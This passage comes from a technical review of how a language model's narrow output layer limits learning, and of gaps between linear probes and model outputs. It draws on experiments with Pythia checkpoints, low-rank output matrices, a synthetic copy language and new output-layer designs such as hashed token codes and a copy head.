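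*W*^⊤*g* is the exact gradient for the hidden state, even though it omits part of *g*. The omitted part describes changes to the logits that no hidden state could produce while *W* stays fixed, such as raising the logit for Canberra and leaving every other token's unchanged. Learning a fact depends on whether the remaining part still favours the right token over its rivals.

It usually does, but it can be weak. Suppose that the rows for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne have length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with one another. The three gradients sum to zero, so the push on Canberra's logit from moving the hidden state is proportional to:

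$$w_C \cdot \sum_v g_v w_v = g_C + 0.9\,(g_S + g_M) = 0.1\, g_C$$

Canberra still rises and Sydney still falls, but a tenth as fast as they would with perpendicular rows. Tokens with rows like Canberra's rise too. Godey and Artzi found this kind of spillover in GPT-2 models on the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907." When the target was "1907", that token still had the largest value in the surviving gradient, but nearby years also had large values, so the gradient partly reflected a period rather than one birth date. Unrelated tokens such as "metry" and "Continued" had large values too.

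In a further test, they moved the logits of trained models the same distance along either the full gradient or the change that an update to the hidden states would produce. Following the full gradient reduced the loss by orders of magnitude more. The difference was smaller in models with a larger *d*, and two Pythia models of different sizes but the same *d* gave almost identical results. This links the inefficiency to *d*, although the test measured single steps and not what a model has learned by the end of training.

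### What a narrow output layer does to learning

Godey and Artzi's eight models with different output ranks show the effect over a longer period. Each had six layers, about two billion parameters and a hidden size of 4,096. They trained on 11 billion tokens with a vocabulary of 49,152. The highest-rank model needed only 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the lowest-rank model had at the end, so it learned about 16 times as fast. These are some of the final scores, in percent:

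| Rank of *W* | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 44.2 | 31.6 | 42.0 |
| 128 | 50.4 | 33.2 | 46.3 |
| 512 | 54.6 | 33.2 | 49.2 |
| 2,048 | 55.2 | 34.0 | 50.5 |
| 4,096 | 56.5 | 34.4 | 50.8 |

Of the six tests, ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA come closest to measuring factual knowledge, because they ask multiple-choice questions about school science. Most of the improvement came below a rank of 512. The difference between the lowest and highest ranks barely changed with training, from 8.8 points after 5 billion tokens to 8.7 after 11 billion, but these runs were short by current standards.

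The low-rank results have two possible causes, because a rank of 32 limits both what *W* can express and the signal it passes back during training. By the earlier estimate for random rows, only one token could reliably rank above the rest at rank 32, compared with about 95 at rank 2,048. Limits on expression should therefore matter little at 2,048, so any benefit from raising the rank further is better evidence of a training effect. Doubling the rank from 2,048 to 4,096 lowered the loss noticeably but added only 0.3 points to the average score.

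Godey and Artzi also designed a synthetic language, SpamLang, to separate limits on learning from limits on expression. Each sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol, so a model only has to copy the last token. They trained models with a *d* of 576 on 41 million tokens, with vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. The models learned the small vocabularies with most learning rates, but no learning rate tested worked for the largest. Generated text sometimes repeated a symbol for a few steps and then drifted to others.

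The failure cannot come from a lack of expressive capacity, because two dimensions would be enough. But the gradient bottleneck may not be the only cause, because each symbol also becomes rarer as the vocabulary grows. Godey and Artzi point out that every symbol still occurs about 300 times at the largest vocabulary size. However, the sequences are 64 tokens long, so those occurrences come from only about five sequences, compared with 625 at the smallest size. Raising *d* while keeping the vocabulary and data fixed would separate the effect of the bottleneck from that of symbol rarity.

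### Missing knowledge or unread knowledge

A gradient bottleneck explains the probe–generation gap only if the hidden state still contains the fact when the answer is wrong. The two gradient formulas suggest that the bottleneck would more often keep the fact out of the hidden state. The row for " Canberra" learns from *g*_v*h*, which does not pass through *W*. The earlier layers, where the model would have to store the fact, learn from *W*^⊤*g*, which does. If this signal is weak, it therefore mainly affects how well the model stores facts. If the earlier layers never learn that Canberra is the capital, the hidden state will not contain that fact, and both the probe and the answer will be wrong.

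A gap could still arise if the earlier layers learned the fact from text that states it in the reverse order, like the imagined article about Volvo Buses that listed the B58. But that gap would depend on which texts the model saw, and a small *d* would at most make the fact harder to learn in the order those texts left out.

The low-rank model and SpamLang experiments leave the question open because neither used probes. In SpamLang the symbol is in the prompt, so it might reach the final hidden state without the output layer using it, or the earlier layers might lose it. If a probe's accuracy fell together with the low-rank models' benchmark scores, that would indicate missing knowledge.

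### Hidden states that run ahead of the output layer

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, did compare probes with outputs during training. They studied Pythia, a family of models whose developers published many checkpoints, or saved copies, from the 143,000 steps of training. One task was to choose between "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". At each checkpoint, they trained a linear probe to read from the final hidden state whether the subject was singular or plural, and checked which verb had the higher logit. They also multiplied hidden states from one checkpoint, *t*, by the unembedding matrix of another, *s*:

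$$z^{(t,s)} = W^{(s)} h^{(t)}$$

Swapping in the output matrix *W* from another checkpoint keeps the hidden state fixed, so any change in the answer comes from *W*. At step 512, less than 0.4% of the way through training, a probe on Pythia-6.9B correctly identified whether the subject was singular or plural in 93% of cases. The model's own matrix ranked the right verb above the wrong one in 50% of cases, which is chance. The best matrix from any other intermediate checkpoint scored 49%. For Pythia-1B, the three figures were 97%, 50% and 49%. By step 2,000, both models gave the right verb every time.

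The rank limit cannot explain the early gap, since the model only had to choose between two verbs. The gap was a temporary readout misalignment. Slower learning in *W* than in the other layers does not fully explain it, because later matrices could not read the early states either. The hidden states also had to change before they lined up with the rows of *W*. The final matrix, which He and colleagues tested separately, did raise accuracy on Pythia-1B's step-1,000 states from 80.0% to 92.5%. But accuracy fell to 56.6% when they rotated the final matrix to match the step-1,000 matrix as closely as possible, so the improvement depended on how the two sets of axes happened to relate.

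Later output matrices did help predict ordinary text. On Wikipedia articles in nine languages, applying the matrix from step 1,000 to Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 256 reduced the loss by 1.50 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Most of that benefit came from languages that Pythia rarely saw in training. For English, the best replacement matrix reduced the loss by only 0.05 nats.

To test whether how fast *W* learns determines the length of the lag, He and colleagues trained models with 31 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, multiplying the learning rate of *W* alone by 0.25, 1 or 4. In these runs, the probe predicted which of four frequency classes the next token would belong to, and the researchers compared its predictions with the class of the model's top choice. The early gap was largest at the lowest learning rate and smallest at the highest. It closed by step 1,024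 in the two faster runs and by step 2,048 in the slowest.

After 0.27 billion tokens, the fastest run's loss was 1.20 nats below the normal run's and 2.08 below the slowest run's. All three runs, and a fourth with a shorter warm-up, finished with losses within 0.06 nats of one another. So a slow output layer delayed the answers without making the final model much worse. He and colleagues ran each setting only once. *W* also held about 42% of the parameters in these small models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B. Because *d* was the same in every run, the experiment changed the size of a gap without changing the rank.

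### Gaps that last to the end of training

Some of the gaps in Pythia were still there at the last checkpoint. These are the accuracies for Pythia-6.9B, in percent, on choices between two tokens:

| Task | Probe before training | Probe at the end | Model's own *W* | Best other *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb after a short phrase ("The keys to the cabinet") | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Verb after "The author that admires the senators" | 73 | 100 | 75 | 79 |
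| Verb after "The author that the senators admire" | 73 | 100 | 91 | 93 |
| Who received an object | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Which of two numbers is larger | 86 | 100 | 63 | 82 |
| Which of two numbers is smaller | 86 | 100 | 45 | 66 |
| Whether a comparison of numbers is true | 89 | 99 | 51 | 66 |

The number tasks have the largest gaps but are the weakest evidence of hidden knowledge. A probe could do them well even on an untrained network, probably by learning the value of each number from its token. He et al. therefore do not take these gaps as proof that the model represents the comparison.

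The sentences with relative clauses are more convincing evidence, particularly in Pythia-1B. For sentences like the one about the author that admires the senators, the probe started at 56%, close to chance, and finished 21 points ahead of the model's answers. But misaligned rows cannot be the whole explanation. Both kinds of relative clause use the same verbs, and so the same rows of *W*, yet Pythia-6.9B scored 75% on one and 91% on the other, so the difference must come from the hidden states.

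These tests also leave out the rest of the vocabulary. On the sentences where Pythia-6.9B preferred the right verb 75% of the time, that verb was never its most probable next token. This is not necessarily an error, because many other words could follow such a prompt, but the scores do not measure what the model would write.

The study also tested capital cities with three sets of prompts. Two sets, of 26 and 120 prompts, used sentences like "The capital of France is". At the end of training, Pythia-6.9B gave the right capital a higher logit than the wrong alternative every time, and ranked it first among all tokens in 96% of cases. He and colleagues did not train a probe on these prompts, but accuracy this high leaves almost no room for a probe to do better. The third set had 36 prompts that listed example pairs such as "Senegal:Dakar". The right capital again beat the alternative every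 time but never ranked first among all tokens, perhaps because the scored answers began with a space and the examples did not.

An exploratory test with 13 prompts about capitals did find something like a gap early in training. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B preferred the right capital in only four prompts. He et al. then applied an approximation of the final *W* to the same hidden states. They got three prompts right with the full approximation and twelve when they kept only eight of its directions. The hidden states may therefore have contained the capitals before the model's output reflected them. But Paris was the wrong alternative in most prompts, so keeping only eight directions may have just removed a general preference for Paris.

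### Rare tasks and rare facts

Garcia argues that misalignment is a stable outcome of training when a task is rare in the training text. Rarity matters because each time "3" appears in the text, the gradient moves the row for "3" towards the hidden state that preceded it, and moves it further when the model gave "3" less probability. Suppose, as an invented example, that one appearance in 10,000 answers a request to count something. Even if the model gives "3" almost no probability in those cases and an average probability of one half in the others, the counting examples supply about one part in 5,000 of the total pull on the row.

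That slows correction but does not by itself make the misalignment stable. The gradients from ordinary uses cancel out once the row fits them, while the gradient from counting continues for as long as the model miscounts. If the hidden state encodes the count in a direction that the other uses do not depend on, the row can gradually move along that direction without affecting them.

Two features of normal training could stop the row from changing. Training ends after a fixed number of steps, usually with a falling learning rate, and most developers use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. In plain gradient descent, the row's component along the counting direction would stop growing when the task's gradient balanced this shrinkage, and the row could then fairly be called stable. A task ten times rarer would produce a component about a tenth as large. This balance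 depends on the task's frequency and the weight decay, not on the rank of *W*. A larger *d* could give the task a direction with less interference from others, but it would not make the task more common.

A model that rarely has to write a count may still track it because that helps predict other things, so its hidden state can contain the count even if it never learns to write it. But a fact about an obscure person is useful for little besides predicting text about that person. If such text is rare, the model gets as little training in storing the fact as in aligning the output layer's row with it, so it is more likely to lack the fact than to store it without being able to write it.

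The answer's tokens can also be common. An obscure author may be called Smith, and training will have adjusted the row for " Smith" many thousands of times in other contexts. Training then has to make the hidden state for the question point towards that existing row. The names most likely to resemble Garcia's case are those with uncommon tokens, and those that appeared in training almost entirely in the context and hardly ever as the next word.

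Ye and colleagues found a much larger gap between their classifier and the model's answers for rare entities than for frequent ones. This fits an explanation based on frequency, but poorly trained rows of *W* would not explain the difference, because the answers were letters and the same rows score those letters for both groups. Researchers could test the frequency explanation more directly by applying He and colleagues' method to OLMo 2, whose training text and checkpoints are public. They could group facts by how often they appear in the text, train answer probes on the final hidden state at several checkpoints, and see whether a gap on rare facts closes, persists or never appears.

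### New output layers

If training through a narrow *W* hinders learning, a different output layer should help, but simple corrections have not worked so far. Godey and Artzi tried pushing the rows of *W* towards being perpendicular, penalizing misdirected logit updates, and sending the error signal back through a different matrix. All three slowed training.

Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras (2026), in *MultiHashFormer*, replace the single list of tokens with short codes. "Cat" might be 12-40-56 and "map" 99-40-3. Both codes contain 40, but no two tokens share a whole code. The output layer predicts the numbers of the code in turn, updating its internal vector after each one. It multiplies their probabilities, then rescales the results so that the probabilities of real tokens sum to one. With *H* numbers per code and *B* possible values for each, the limit on the rank of the log-probabilities rises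 from about *d* to:

$$\min(B,\; H \times d)$$

For a model with *d* = 2,048, four numbers per code and 16,384 values, the limit is 8,192. The numbers all still depend on one hidden state, so Godey and Artzi's argument about the returning signal also applies to this design.

Xue and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens and compared them with standard ones. They tried a smaller and a larger version of the code layer. At one billion parameters, they also added two layers to a standard model, so that its size roughly matched that of the model with the larger version. These are some of the scores, in percent, for the larger version:

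| Benchmark | Standard, 1B | Two more layers, 1B | Codes, 1B | Standard, 3B | Codes, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 30.4 | 30.7 | 35.3 | 28.6 | 37.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 59.9 | 60.2 | 64.4 | 60.2 | 66.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 31.6 | 31.2 | 29.8 | 31.8 | 34.6 |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, which a reader can work out only from the whole passage. Xue and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the higher rank. In support of this, the standard model hardly improved when it grew from one to three billion parameters with the same *d*, while the model with codes improved. But the codes also change how the model represents its input, and each result comes from a single training run. With 100 million parameters, adding layers to a standard model helped more than adding codes on most tasks.

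They suggest that accuracy on OpenBookQA drops at one billion parameters because a large number of possible values weakens the representation of rare factual tokens. This is the only result they connect to factual knowledge, and the drop is small, at 1.8 points, or nine of the test's 500 questions. At three billion parameters, the same design beat the standard model by 2.8 points. None of the ten English benchmarks tests whether a model can write a fact from memory without answer options or a passage.

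Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, give the model a second way to produce a token. About 60% of the tokens in a common training set have already appeared earlier in the same context, and a small additional layer, the copy head, can point to one of those earlier positions. The ordinary output layer decides how much weight, λ, to give it:

$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda\, p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

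The copy head scores positions in the context and does not use a row of *W* for the copied token. Its errors therefore reach the earlier layers by a different route, with much less compression. Models with a copy head and 1.7 billion parameters reached the final loss of standard models 1.25 to 2 times as fast. They also got better at predicting tokens that they did not copy, which suggests that the earlier layers themselves had learned more.

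If a wider route for the training signal helped models store facts, they should also do better on closed-book questions, whose answers are not in the prompt to copy. There is little sign of this in the published scores. Among the seven standard benchmarks, the largest gains were 2.5 to 4.0 points on LAMBADA, where the missing word often appears earlier in the passage. On the two ARC science tests, the copy head changed accuracy by between −2.9 and +0.6 points across three versions of the model. The ARC tests supply the possible answers, and nobody has reported answer probes for these models, so the scores cannot show whether the copy head changed how much the models know or how well their answers reflect it.
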